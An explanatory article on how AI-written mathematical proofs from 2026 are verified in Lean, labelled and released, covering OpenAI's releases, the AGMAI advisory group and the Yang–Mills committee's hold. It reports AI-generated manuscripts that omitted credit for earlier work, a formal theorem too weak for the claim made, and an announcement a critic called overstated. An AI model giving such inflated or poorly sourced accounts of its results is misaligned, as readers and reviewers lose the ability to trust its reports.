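# Releasing AI-generated mathematics in tiers: verified results, unverified results and the cost of reviewing each

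## How AI-written proofs are checked and published

In 2026 AI systems began solving open problems in mathematics faster than mathematicians could read the solutions. A computer has checked every step of some of these proofs, usually with Lean, a programming language built for this purpose. The rest are ordinary papers that a person has to read to find out whether they are right. Tiered release means distinguishing the two groups at publication. A laboratory can publish the checked results first, mark every result with the checks it has passed, or publish the groups in different places. A tier is a group of released results with the same verification status. The value of tiers depends mostly on how they affect the workload of reviewers, the fairly small number of experts who can decide whether a result is correct and new and whether it credits the work it builds on.

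The events that raised this question took less than four months. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came out on 1 August, with a manuscript and a Lean-checked proof for each of ten results. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) followed on 8 September, with a written proof and a Lean proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 21 September nine mathematicians and physicists announced AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, to advise AI companies on releasing such work. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts. Around 45% of them included some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dated 26 October, announced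 three more results, in harmonic analysis, complexity theory and quantum field theory, each with a different release route. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which he had produced with Anthropic's AI, Claude.

### Proofs, papers and referees

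About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements ending with the theorem. Each statement must be either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026) repeats this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* but calls mathematicians' claim to live by it "a convenient lie", because he knows of nobody who ever submitted an article in that form. Published proofs are written in prose and leave out whatever a trained reader is expected to supply. Checking a proof means filling in those gaps, which requires a specialist in the same field and a lot of time.

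A new paper usually appears first as a preprint, a version the author posts publicly before journal review. Most mathematicians use the arXiv server, whose moderators screen submissions, sometimes for a few days, without peer-reviewing them. The author also sends the paper to a journal, where an editor asks one or more specialists, called referees, to read it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who has edited a mathematics journal, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that a journal separately evaluates whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. The process can be quick. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) was submitted in March 2025, accepted on 23 June and published on 15 July. Long and difficult papers can spend a year or more with referees.

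Referees miss errors, and no mathematician can personally verify every result that a new piece of work needs. People therefore rely on papers by authors they know or in journals they trust, which the Simons Foundation calls a "trust bottleneck". AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for the content. Those who make a significant advance also travel to give seminars and answer colleagues' questions about it. A reader who gets stuck on a step can write to an author who knows why it is there.

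The person who prompts an AI for a proof may be unable to follow the argument, let alone repair it. OpenAI said its system had generated the arguments in its August release, but its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Over the following days, Scientific American reported, experts who read the nearly 250 pages found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Only someone who knows the literature would notice this, because a Lean check doesn't cover citations.

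### Lean, the kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a proof assistant as well as a programming language: a computer checks every step of any proof that someone writes in it. Leonardo de Moura released it in 2013. Older proof assistants such as Coq, Isabelle and Mizar do the same job, but none has as many users among mathematicians. Formalization is the work of rewriting a theorem and its proof in such a language. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

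```
theorem small_sum : 17 + 18 = 35 := rfl
```

The part between the colon and the sign `:=` is the formal statement. The part after `:=` is the proof, in this case the single word `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", an instruction to work out both sides and confirm that they come to the same thing. Change 35 to 36 and the statement is still perfectly good Lean. It just happens to be false, and Lean will reject this proof and any other that someone offers for it. Mathematicians say "theorem" for the statement and for the statement together with its proof, usually without harm. With Lean the difference matters, because a person can write down a formal statement years before anyone proves it, and can also write down the wrong one. (The sum comes from Kontorovich, who uses it to point out that Lean will certify a fact of no interest whatever.)

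Whether a proof comes from a human, an automated search or a language model, Lean reduces it to elementary steps, and the kernel, a small part of the program, accepts or rejects each one. Readers have to trust the kernel, but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof. This is about as close as working mathematics comes to Hilbert's definition of a proof, including its fixed list of starting axioms. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems in Alpöge's release depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also rechecked all 175,187 files of the proof with the kernel, which rejected none.

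Most research mathematics needs far more vocabulary than addition does. Mathlib, Lean's main library, supplies much of it through a large collection of definitions and theorems that human experts review before they go in. For example, the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, a particular function of a complex variable, so stating it in Lean requires a definition of that function. Loeffler and Stoll reported in 2025 on the project that added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. The statement had no proof at that point, and it stayed in the library for more than a year, where specialists could inspect it.

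When Alpöge's files arrived, Mathlib already had a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, so nobody had to judge whether he or Claude had stated it correctly. Volunteers made a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement and ran comparator, a program that tests whether a Lean file proves exactly the theorem in a given statement file. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), comparator and a second, independent tool both found a match, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and the kernel and several other proof checkers accepted the proof. The communities certified the proof the day after its release. Many other open problems have no statement in Mathlib, so someone has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

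Until recently, formalization was so slow that tiers based on it would have been nearly empty. Software engineers with a few free hours at weekends worked through pieces of the prime number theorem, a classical result about how primes thin out, and a group at a 2025 workshop still needed five eight-hour days to finish. AI systems have made formalization much faster, though unevenly. OpenAI needed 17 hours to formalize and check its Navier–Stokes proof. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) gives the dates for the October results. In harmonic analysis and complexity theory, the formalization was ready the day after the written proof. In quantum field theory, the first written proof dates from 9 September and the formal verification from 16 October. A laboratory that waits for Lean verification before publishing might therefore wait a day or more than a month, and it may not know in advance which.

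### What "verified" can mean

An announcement that a proof is "verified" can mean that Lean has checked it, that an expert has read it, or that a journal has accepted it. 张 reports that OpenAI had formalized the proofs of all three October results in Lean, and that they still awaited independent verification by the academic community, so a computer had checked the steps but outside specialists had not yet gone through the work. One of the results is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve a basic type of logic problem. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three people who first proposed the hypothesis, agreed to lead a group with Ryan Williams of MIT that would check and explain the disproof. They wrote that nobody should treat their involvement as certification.

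In the unit-distance result of May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often a single distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI said that a group of external mathematicians had checked the proof, and the same mathematicians wrote a companion paper explaining it, so people could answer questions about the argument from the beginning. For the Riemann hypothesis, certainty came before explanation, and the Lean and Mathlib communities ended their certificate by saying they looked forward to work explaining the new ideas in the proof.

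Journal acceptance differs from other checks because a few people, whose names readers seldom learn, judge whether a result is interesting as well as correct. A status label, which is a mark on a published result showing what has passed a check, is therefore of little use if it contains only the word "verified". It also needs to include the kind of check and who or what carried it out.

### The advisory group and its survey

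AGMAI, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has tried harder than any other body to turn these distinctions into advice for laboratories. Its *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine members: François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris, Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten of the Institute, Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge, Martin Hairer of EPFL and Imperial College London, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Ravi Vakil of Stanford and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard.

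The group began when OpenAI asked some of the nine about forming an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited the others. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, adds that OpenAI was reacting to a public statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then. He insists that the group is independent: members take no pay, nobody from a company joins their discussions, and apart from ordinary confidentiality they have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public. He also concedes that its role is purely advisory, that laboratories can ignore it, and that nine people "clearly don't form a representative sample" of mathematicians. Jerome Buzzi, replying under the post, doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academics to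 teach them academic standards had they cared to. Hairer argued for taking part because mathematicians who refuse to say how to do better are in a poor position to complain.

AGMAI's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing many results that the company said it had but had not yet shown. The group posted a feedback form with its announcement on 21 September and published its recommendations eight days later, after more than 600 replies. AGMAI says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them. This is decent evidence of what engaged mathematicians wanted, but weaker evidence about the profession as a whole, because the respondents selected themselves, a plurality can be less than half, and the questions concerned one situation at one company. The recommendations begin by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders cannot use, a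 request that goes well beyond release policy. AGMAI's members do not endorse this practice, and the remaining recommendations are advice for laboratories that continue it.

### Tiers by time, venue and label

A laboratory that releases results in tiers by time publishes its checked results first and holds the others until they pass a check or a fixed date arrives. Reviewers then have less to read at once, but other mathematicians may meanwhile spend months on a problem that somebody has already solved. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the physicists who examined OpenAI's proof in quantum field theory, at first withheld the material while they reviewed it. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they still defend a short, fixed hold, but on 25 November they released everything they had left and marked each item as unassessed.

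Sorting by venue means keeping results in separate repositories with different standards of entry. Mathematics has long separated preprint servers from journals, and Lean's users have been building a finer division. Mathlib requires thorough human review. Lean Pool, a repository for formalizations outside Mathlib's scope, relies on automatic style checks and the judgement of language models, which lets it grow faster. It still does not accept any file containing `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing piece of proof. Lean's official site describes Tau Ceti, a library built on Mathlib in which AI contributors write and review the code while humans set the direction. All three contain formal proofs, so the venue indicates how much human attention the code has had. For papers, AGMAI wants laboratories to use scholarly repositories that no AI company controls, with a permanent identifier for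 every item and a record of later changes.

With tiers by label, all results are released together, each with its own status label. The reviewer decides what to read, and a wrong or vague label wastes the reviewer's time. AGMAI asks laboratories to formalize as much as they can and, where this would delay a release too long, to state clearly how far the formalization has got. For example, a paper might have a formal proof that assumes certain standard results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the announcement of the 6 October release, follows part of this advice. The company put the manuscripts in its own GitHub repository and said it was still looking into community-hosted alternatives. It also promised to add formalizations as it obtained them, so a paper can later move out of the unformalized tier.

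## Publishing everything at once with a status label

A laboratory that labels the status of its results can publish them all on the day it has them, which helps people already working on the same problems. Someone who has spent a year on a conjecture would rather hear now that an AI system has probably settled it than wait months for certainty. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, had tried many times with ChatGPT to answer a long-standing question about an infinite group called Thompson's group F. The morning after OpenAI's October release, he found an answer in the company's list of results, as he recalls in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short signed responses on a mathematics blog. If OpenAI had waited until it could formalize everything, he might have gone on trying for months. Mathematicians were worse off still while OpenAI was announcing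 results without showing them, because they knew that some open problems had been solved but not which ones.

Publication also lets outsiders start checking and using the work. The October release included a 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros still in question all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis places them all on the line at 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 and so, by symmetry, that none has a real part below 1/8. This rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip, whereas earlier work had ruled them out only in thin regions at the edges that narrow with height. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) cited an independent rerun of the Lean check and a follow-up paper. Other people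 were able to build on the result before Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis superseded it six weeks later.

Readers also differ in how sure they need to be. Someone using a theorem in their own proof can insist on a Lean check, while someone looking for ideas can start with a manuscript that may be wrong. Roman Sauer, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory. He wrote that he was stunned to find it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He doesn't mention whether either solution had a Lean proof, which hardly mattered for his purpose.

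The argument about wasted months is weaker for unformalized results, because it assumes that the problem is solved. If the proof is wrong, researchers may abandon a problem that is still open. A doctoral student who sees the label "not formalized" has to decide whether to drop a thesis topic without knowing how likely the proof is to be correct.

### AGMAI's conditions

On 29 September AGMAI set out as its first principle that laboratories with significant results should release them responsibly and "as soon as possible". A statement of formalization status may replace a Lean proof only where the wait for the proof would be unacceptable. AGMAI also said that a good formalization should come with, among other things, a comparator challenge file containing only the formal statement and a file called formalization.yaml. It would also like machine-readable data linking each theorem in the paper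 to its counterpart in Lean.

OpenAI's August release had already included a useful file of this kind, formalization.yaml. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, it listed twelve main results, with the name of each Lean theorem, the file containing it and the axioms it used. Readers could check whether the formal statements matched the papers by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which made clear that it was not peer review.

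AGMAI did not specify how long a delay would be unacceptable. Formalization can take a day or more than a month, so a laboratory could defend almost any choice. Some of the group's other requests also take time. It wants laboratories to search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas and cite them, and to rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction and precise statements, so that mathematicians don't have to do this work. A laboratory that did all of this for several hundred manuscripts could not publish them immediately.

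### What OpenAI released on 6 October

OpenAI gave the advice its first large test a week later, when it released 722 manuscripts on GitHub. They belonged to 372 result families, the company's term for groups of manuscripts about one open problem. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, and the average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Some manuscripts were older. The one on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems computers can solve even approximately, is dated 23 September, about two weeks before the release.

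Some problems in the release have not been fully solved. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions of special cases for another 27% (about 100), which leaves nearly 40 in neither group. The claimed full solutions come to about 6% of the 4,000 problems attempted, but the apparent proofs covered 90 of the 500 problems on one AI-compiled list of the most important in mathematics. Lean can check a proof of a special case as well as a proof of the whole conjecture, so a reader needs to know both how much of the problem a paper solves and whether Lean has checked it.

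OpenAI's main warning, in the repository's introductory README file, was that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The quotation comes from *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website that covers part of the release. Constantin adds that OpenAI promised to fix problems quickly and keep every earlier version public, and that each paper has its own citation block. A mathematician can therefore cite exactly the version they read, even after OpenAI replaces it. The company also keeps a public history of changes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to use this history within a day, when it withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error.

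### How many had a Lean proof

Published figures for the share of the release that has been checked differ, mostly because they count different things. One of the two 45% figures is unrelated to Lean.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 722 | Manuscripts in the original release | 6 October |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after the three withdrawals | 7 October |
| 300, or about 42% | "Top-line results" that OpenAI said it had formalized, as a share of the 719 manuscripts | Reported 9 October |
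| Around 45% | Manuscripts with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog | After the release |
| 45% | Share of problems solved, from an earlier OpenAI announcement | Before the release |

The figure of 300 comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. Leech and colleagues also report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. The Xena blog's figure is 45%, and the difference may be about 25 manuscripts whose Lean code does not prove the main theorem. The two counts may also differ because they date from different days, as OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalizations.

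None of these figures is a share of the 372 families. If each of the 300 formalized results belonged to a different family, about four in five families would contain one, so someone browsing by family could think Lean had checked far more than it had. By OpenAI's count, 419 of the 719 manuscripts had no formal proof of their main result. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that, even for the other 300, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

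### Whether readers saw the labels

Labels help only people who see them before deciding what to believe. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it was sharing formalizations of "many of the proofs", but it didn't say how many or warn readers about the others. Readers had to go to the repository to find that warning.

In the repository, OpenAI keeps the Lean documentation in a separate folder from the papers and numbers it by family. *OpenAI Math Collection* made the status easier to find. By 7 October it covered 103 families and 188 papers, mainly in theoretical computer science and combinatorics, and it placed a Lean badge next to each family with a formalization. This work took a day at most, so effort can't be the reason for hiding the labels. But a badge for a whole family is too coarse to show which of its papers Lean has checked. The Unique Games family, for example, has one badge for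 at least four papers. One is on the conjecture, and others give direct proofs about Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and Min-UnCut, which are standard problems on networks.

Some manuscripts in the release also depend on others. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues described as unconfirmed. The paper's label needs to include the status of both results, because an expert could read all 62 pages, find no mistake and still not know whether the theorem is true. According to Retraction Watch, only one of the three withdrawn manuscripts contained the sign error, and the other two were withdrawn because they relied on its construction.

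Many people saw the results without visiting the repository, so a warning in its README was of little use to them. Wu woke up to a series of messages containing the same PDF and had to ask where it came from. By then he had read the group theory section, which covered almost all the major open problems in his field. His account in Proofs and Prompts presents the results as settled: Thompson's group F is non-amenable, the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture is false, and the Boone–Higman conjecture is completely solved. He wonders how OpenAI did it, but he never asks which proofs anyone had checked.

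### How the press described the results

Constantin told her readers that only some of the proofs had Lean versions and repeated OpenAI's warning about the rest. The article's subheading cited a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and doubted whether anyone had properly checked all the results. Signal Desk gave the figure of 300 out of 719 and explained that even the Lean files needed human attention.

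Some other news stories left the labels out of the headline and summary line, the parts that most people see. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026), The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* do not mention verification in either place. Between them, their summary lines do mention the single prompt, the 4,000 problems and the three hours of computing.

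Other coverage mentioned checking but did not make clear which results had passed. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quoted Scientific American's statement that many of the results had already passed Lean and were "therefore all but certain to be correct". The quoted passage then lists the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, improvements to important algorithms and progress on the Riemann hypothesis, without indicating which of these had passed. It calls these results "claimed", but a casual reader would probably assume that Lean had checked them all.

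General caution can also mislead readers by understating the status of results that Lean has checked. The subheading of TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) described the findings as still under review. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, referred on 22 October to "claimed proofs" of the Kakeya conjecture in two settings. The wording is safe, but readers can't tell from it whether a Lean proof exists. A handful of articles can't establish how often the press drops a label, but these mostly dropped it where space was shortest. This suggests that a laboratory should put the status in the title or first line of any text it expects people to copy.

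### Whether the unchecked papers borrowed credit

When the tiers share one repository, readers may judge the unformalized papers by the checked ones next to them. The zeta-function result attracted much of the early praise. Kontorovich, quoted in TechSpot, said a human author would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" for it. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction", and in the same sentence he called OpenAI's results as a whole "almost unbelievable".

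That paper was atypical and among the best verified in the release. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for a mismatch. It also came from outside OpenAI's standard procedure, and according to Constantin a human had edited the write-up for readability. Leech and colleagues suspect that it took far more than three hours of computing. Admiration for it is therefore poor evidence about an unformalized manuscript from a single prompt.

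Santens's sentence and Wu's account suggest that some credit spread, at least on the first day. Neither proves that the shared repository caused it, since a bare list of famous problems with OpenAI's name on it might have had the same effect. Mathematicians who opened the papers were less generous. Henry Wilton, who cares about more than a dozen problems on the list, reported in Proofs and Prompts after a cursory glance that the write-ups "vary wildly in quality", and he expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months. Brendan Hassett of Brown University told The Verge that the write-up he knew best made little sense on a quick read, according to Signal Desk. So the borrowed credit seems to have lasted only until readers opened a paper in their own field, which journalists, university administrators and most students will never do.

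Discredit can spread between tiers in the same way. Retraction Watch's headline compared the three withdrawn preprints with the total of 722 manuscripts, and a reader who saw only the headline would have no reason to trust the Lean-checked results more than the others. A laboratory that wants credit for its checked work therefore has its own reasons to keep the tiers visibly separate.

### How mathematicians reacted

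Supporters mostly talked about the mathematics. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford pointed to the results on the Riemann hypothesis, a special case of the Hodge conjecture and the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which he thought came from ingenious uses of existing techniques. Signal Desk found this encouraging because it suggests that experts had underestimated how much was within reach. Sauer concluded that mathematicians should broaden their idea of what they do instead of limiting themselves to work that still looks human. Nicholas Williams welcomed the new facts but thought mathematicians would need a while to digest the papers, and he felt sad for people who enjoy solving problems.

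Wilton was the harshest critic in Proofs and Prompts. He described open problems as a resource that the community had built over decades or centuries, and the release as "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". He objected that OpenAI named no authors, submitted nothing to journals and had not disclosed how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The complaint about disclosure is only partly fair, since OpenAI published the approximate number of problems attempted, though not a list. Henry Bradford was more worried that bright young people may no longer see a reason to spend years learning to do research.

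Most of these objections concern the number of results, the pace and the company's motives, which better labels would not address. Better labels would help with one complaint. According to Signal Desk's summary, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told The Verge that mathematicians could read work that might be incorrect, wait for other people to read it, or wait for formalization. A defender of immediate release can reply that it lets mathematicians choose among these options, so those who prefer to wait for Lean can do so without making others wait.

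That reply works for a reader with nothing at stake, but less well for someone whose grant proposal or dissertation depends on the problem. Waiting could leave that person unsure for months whether to continue, while competitors may already be building on the result. A precise label would at least show whether a formal proof exists and exactly which theorem it covers. OpenAI's readers often had to work this out for themselves, and several researchers told The Verge that the Lean statements did not consistently match the papers. The write-ups made the task harder. OpenAI acknowledged room for improvement and committed to better citations, exposition and presentation in future releases. Signal Desk wanted OpenAI to go further and release fewer results at a time, with full formalization where feasible. This would sacrifice some of the speed that AGMAI had requested a week before the release.

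## Holding results back until they have been checked

A laboratory can avoid many of the problems with labels by publishing results only after someone has checked them. Each proof then comes out with an account of what it does and does not establish, so readers don't have to look for warnings elsewhere. Reviewers can also ask for missing citations before journalists credit the wrong people. However, everyone else has to wait. Much of the practical experience with this approach comes from five physicists who held back OpenAI's proofs about Yang–Mills theory. After a month, they were convinced that a short, fixed hold was a good idea, but that they shouldn't be the ones to impose it.

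### The announcement of 26 October

Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published in 1954, underlies the modern description of forces such as the one that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. The quarks' own masses account for very little of the mass of ordinary matter. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, explains that most of it comes from the energy of the particles' motion and interaction, and that gluons, which have no rest mass, play a leading part. Physicists can calculate these effects, and accelerator experiments confirm their predictions.

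Until this autumn, though, nobody had proved that such a theory exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI's model proved this, which is half of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The other half is to prove the "mass gap", which means that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero. That half remains open, so the prize is still unclaimed.

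According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), OpenAI's results began with pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks, and continued to quantum chromodynamics, which adds the quarks, and then to a grand unified theory meant to describe the Standard Model of particle physics at extremely small distances. OpenAI called the manuscripts for this work and the other two October results "a form of raw research data". To turn the data into understanding, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups around each result. According to DoNews, the shepherds were to read and verify the proof, write an accessible explanation, check which earlier work the proof draws on, and decide how to make the material public. OpenAI therefore left the timing to the shepherds, who advised three different release strategies.

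The Yang–Mills group, which called itself the Shepherding Committee, decided to withhold the proof while its members reviewed it. Its chair was David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the force between quarks. The other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, where Gross works, introduced the group as a collaboration to interpret the result. The next day, Lausson (2026) reported in *OpenAI affirme avoir résolu l'une des plus grandes énigmes de la physique* that only these five had permission to read the proof.

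The timeline below combines the committee's statements with the dates that 张 gave for the proof and its formalization.

| Date | Event | Days since the first written proof |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI has a first written proof in quantum field theory | 0 |
| 16 October | Lean verification is complete | 37 |
| 26 October | OpenAI announces the result, and the committee withholds the proof | 47 |
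| 3 November | The committee reports good progress on pure Yang–Mills theory | 55 |
| 25 November | The committee releases all the material it still holds | 77 |

Formalization took almost half of the 77 days. The committee held the result back for the last 30, and this was the controversial part because everybody knew by then that the proof existed.

### What the committee found

The committee waited because OpenAI had approached it with an important claim that it had not expected or asked for. Its members thought they had a responsibility to check such a claim before distributing it, and they wanted a policy they could apply to anyone, not only to OpenAI.

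In their second statement, on 3 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that they were concentrating on the Lean proof for pure Yang–Mills theory, which they hoped to release the following week. They were comparing its definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formalization with the written argument. The committee also issued a list of rules and procedures with this statement and promised a full day's notice before any release of AI-produced material, so that outside readers could at least all start at the same time.

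In the comparison, the committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This mistake is easy to make in an existence theorem, which asserts that something meets a list of conditions. If the list is too short, something less interesting may meet it too. For example, a theorem asserting only that some quantum field theory exists in four dimensions would be satisfied by a theory whose particles never interact, and physicists have had such theories for decades. The committee formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. OpenAI had been right about its result, but the original formal theorem was not sufficient grounds for believing it.

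The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues cited both faults as reasons for a brief hold. They limited the proposal to material whose publication a laboratory leaves to a group like theirs, and compared it to arXiv's moderation hold, which researchers already accept. They argued that their questions were harder than the moderators' and needed more time.

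The comparison with arXiv is fair only up to a point. ArXiv's moderators need only a few days because they don't referee papers, and an author whose paper is waiting there has usually not told the newspapers about it. OpenAI announced a famous theorem while its proof stayed private for weeks, so the public had the claim without the account that was supposed to come with it. Holding back the announcement as well would have been much closer to arXiv's practice.

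The committee also never tried a fixed period. On 3 November it expected to finish one part of the material "very soon", and on 25 November it still had no assessment ready for the rest. A two-week limit set at the start would have expired with much of the work undone. The case is therefore good evidence that experts find real faults when they check before release, but it offers little evidence that they can do so quickly.

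### Objections to the hold

Within a day of the announcement, AGMAI asked for immediate release, in a request that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon on 27 October. AGMAI expressed great respect for the scientists OpenAI had chosen but gave two reasons to overrule them. First, it argued that understanding should develop in the open, with the same access for everyone. Second, OpenAI had said the earlier delay was to wait for the Lean formalization, which by its own account was now complete, so AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" for further delay.

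The committee's later findings rebut the argument about Lean, because whether the formal theorem described Yang–Mills theory was still an open scientific question on 27 October, and the answer at that point was "not quite". But they don't rebut the argument about access. The committee's work didn't have to be limited to five people, and a larger readership might have spotted the weak theorem sooner.

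Restricting access made it especially hard to check whether proofs gave proper credit. Researchers are best placed to notice when a proof borrows from their own work, but they could not see the manuscripts during the hold. Five eminent physicists know much of the literature, but they can't know it as well as all the people who wrote it. In August, outside experts had found the missing citations within days because the manuscripts were public.

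Competitors were at a disadvantage too. By 25 November the committee had offered to look at other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and had received several submissions. People who submitted work could still publish whenever they liked, and the committee did not promise to review every submission. But a committee that reads a rival's unpublished proof while also assessing competing work has an advantage the competitors lack, however scrupulous its members are.

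OpenAI could have answered much of AGMAI's objection by publishing the formal statement, with its definitions, on 26 October and leaving only the proof with the committee. The flaw that justified the hold was in the statement. Anyone who knew both Lean and quantum field theory could have helped look for it while the committee checked the written argument and the citations. Publishing only the statement would not have satisfied people who wanted to learn the method or to know whether OpenAI had used their ideas.

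The other dispute was about authority. AGMAI can only advise companies. The Shepherding Committee had power over the release, but that power came from OpenAI, not from other physicists. Expertise doesn't settle who should have it, because there were leading experts in both groups. Jaffe, who served on the committee, and Edward Witten, who belongs to AGMAI, together wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the Yang–Mills problem, yet their groups disagreed about whether the public should see the proof.

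### The release of 25 November

The committee conceded the point about authority. It wrote that the group that applies a delay should not also set the policy, and that physicists should decide the matter in an open discussion, preferably under a professional society. Until that discussion took place, the committee would stop delaying releases. It published all the remaining OpenAI material as received, including both the Lean and the informal proofs, and promised to release anything that arrived later. It marked each item "unassessed", listed the problems it knew of, and said that the release was not an endorsement. It planned to recruit experts to help with the assessments, which it would release as they became ready.

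In effect, the committee switched from separating results by release time to separating them by label, though it still believed that holding results back was better. Its label, "unassessed", was more careful than most of those on OpenAI's October manuscripts because it did not imply that anyone had looked at the work. The list of known problems also gave readers a place to start.

The same day, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an unnamed outside critic who had looked through the part on chiral gauge theories, which treat left-handed and right-handed particles differently, as the Standard Model does. OpenAI had said this part contained a rigorous existence proof of a unified completion of the Standard Model. The critic called that description "simply fraudulent" because the construction has no Higgs field and includes nothing about spontaneous symmetry breaking. In the Standard Model, the Higgs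 field breaks a symmetry, which gives other particles their masses. A unified theory built on the larger symmetry group SU(5), as this one is, also needs a way to break that symmetry down to the one physicists observe.

If the critic is right about the missing parts, OpenAI's description was badly overstated, although this wouldn't show that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. A supporter of holds can say that the committee wanted to resolve exactly this kind of mismatch between a theorem and its announcement before publication. An opponent can reply that OpenAI had been advertising "completions of the Standard Model" since 26 October. For a month, people outside the committee couldn't compare that phrase with the construction, and once they had the files, one of them raised a specific objection within the day. The opponent's argument is stronger, because the claim was already public while the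 evidence was held back.

Yang and Mills published their 1954 theory along with its known problems. In a 2019 interview retold by DoNews, Yang, then 96, recalled that the theory seemed to require a particle with charge but no mass, which nobody had ever seen. He and Mills hesitated for a long time before publishing, and did so partly because they found the theory so beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had obtained similar results earlier but did not publish them because he could not persuade himself that such particles existed. DoNews counts four Nobel Prizes for later physics that rests on the equations. One famous success is weak evidence for a release policy, because flawed papers that led nowhere are forgotten. Yang and Mills could also state their problem openly because they understood their own theory, while someone releasing an AI-written manuscript may not know what to disclose.

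### Local smoothing and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

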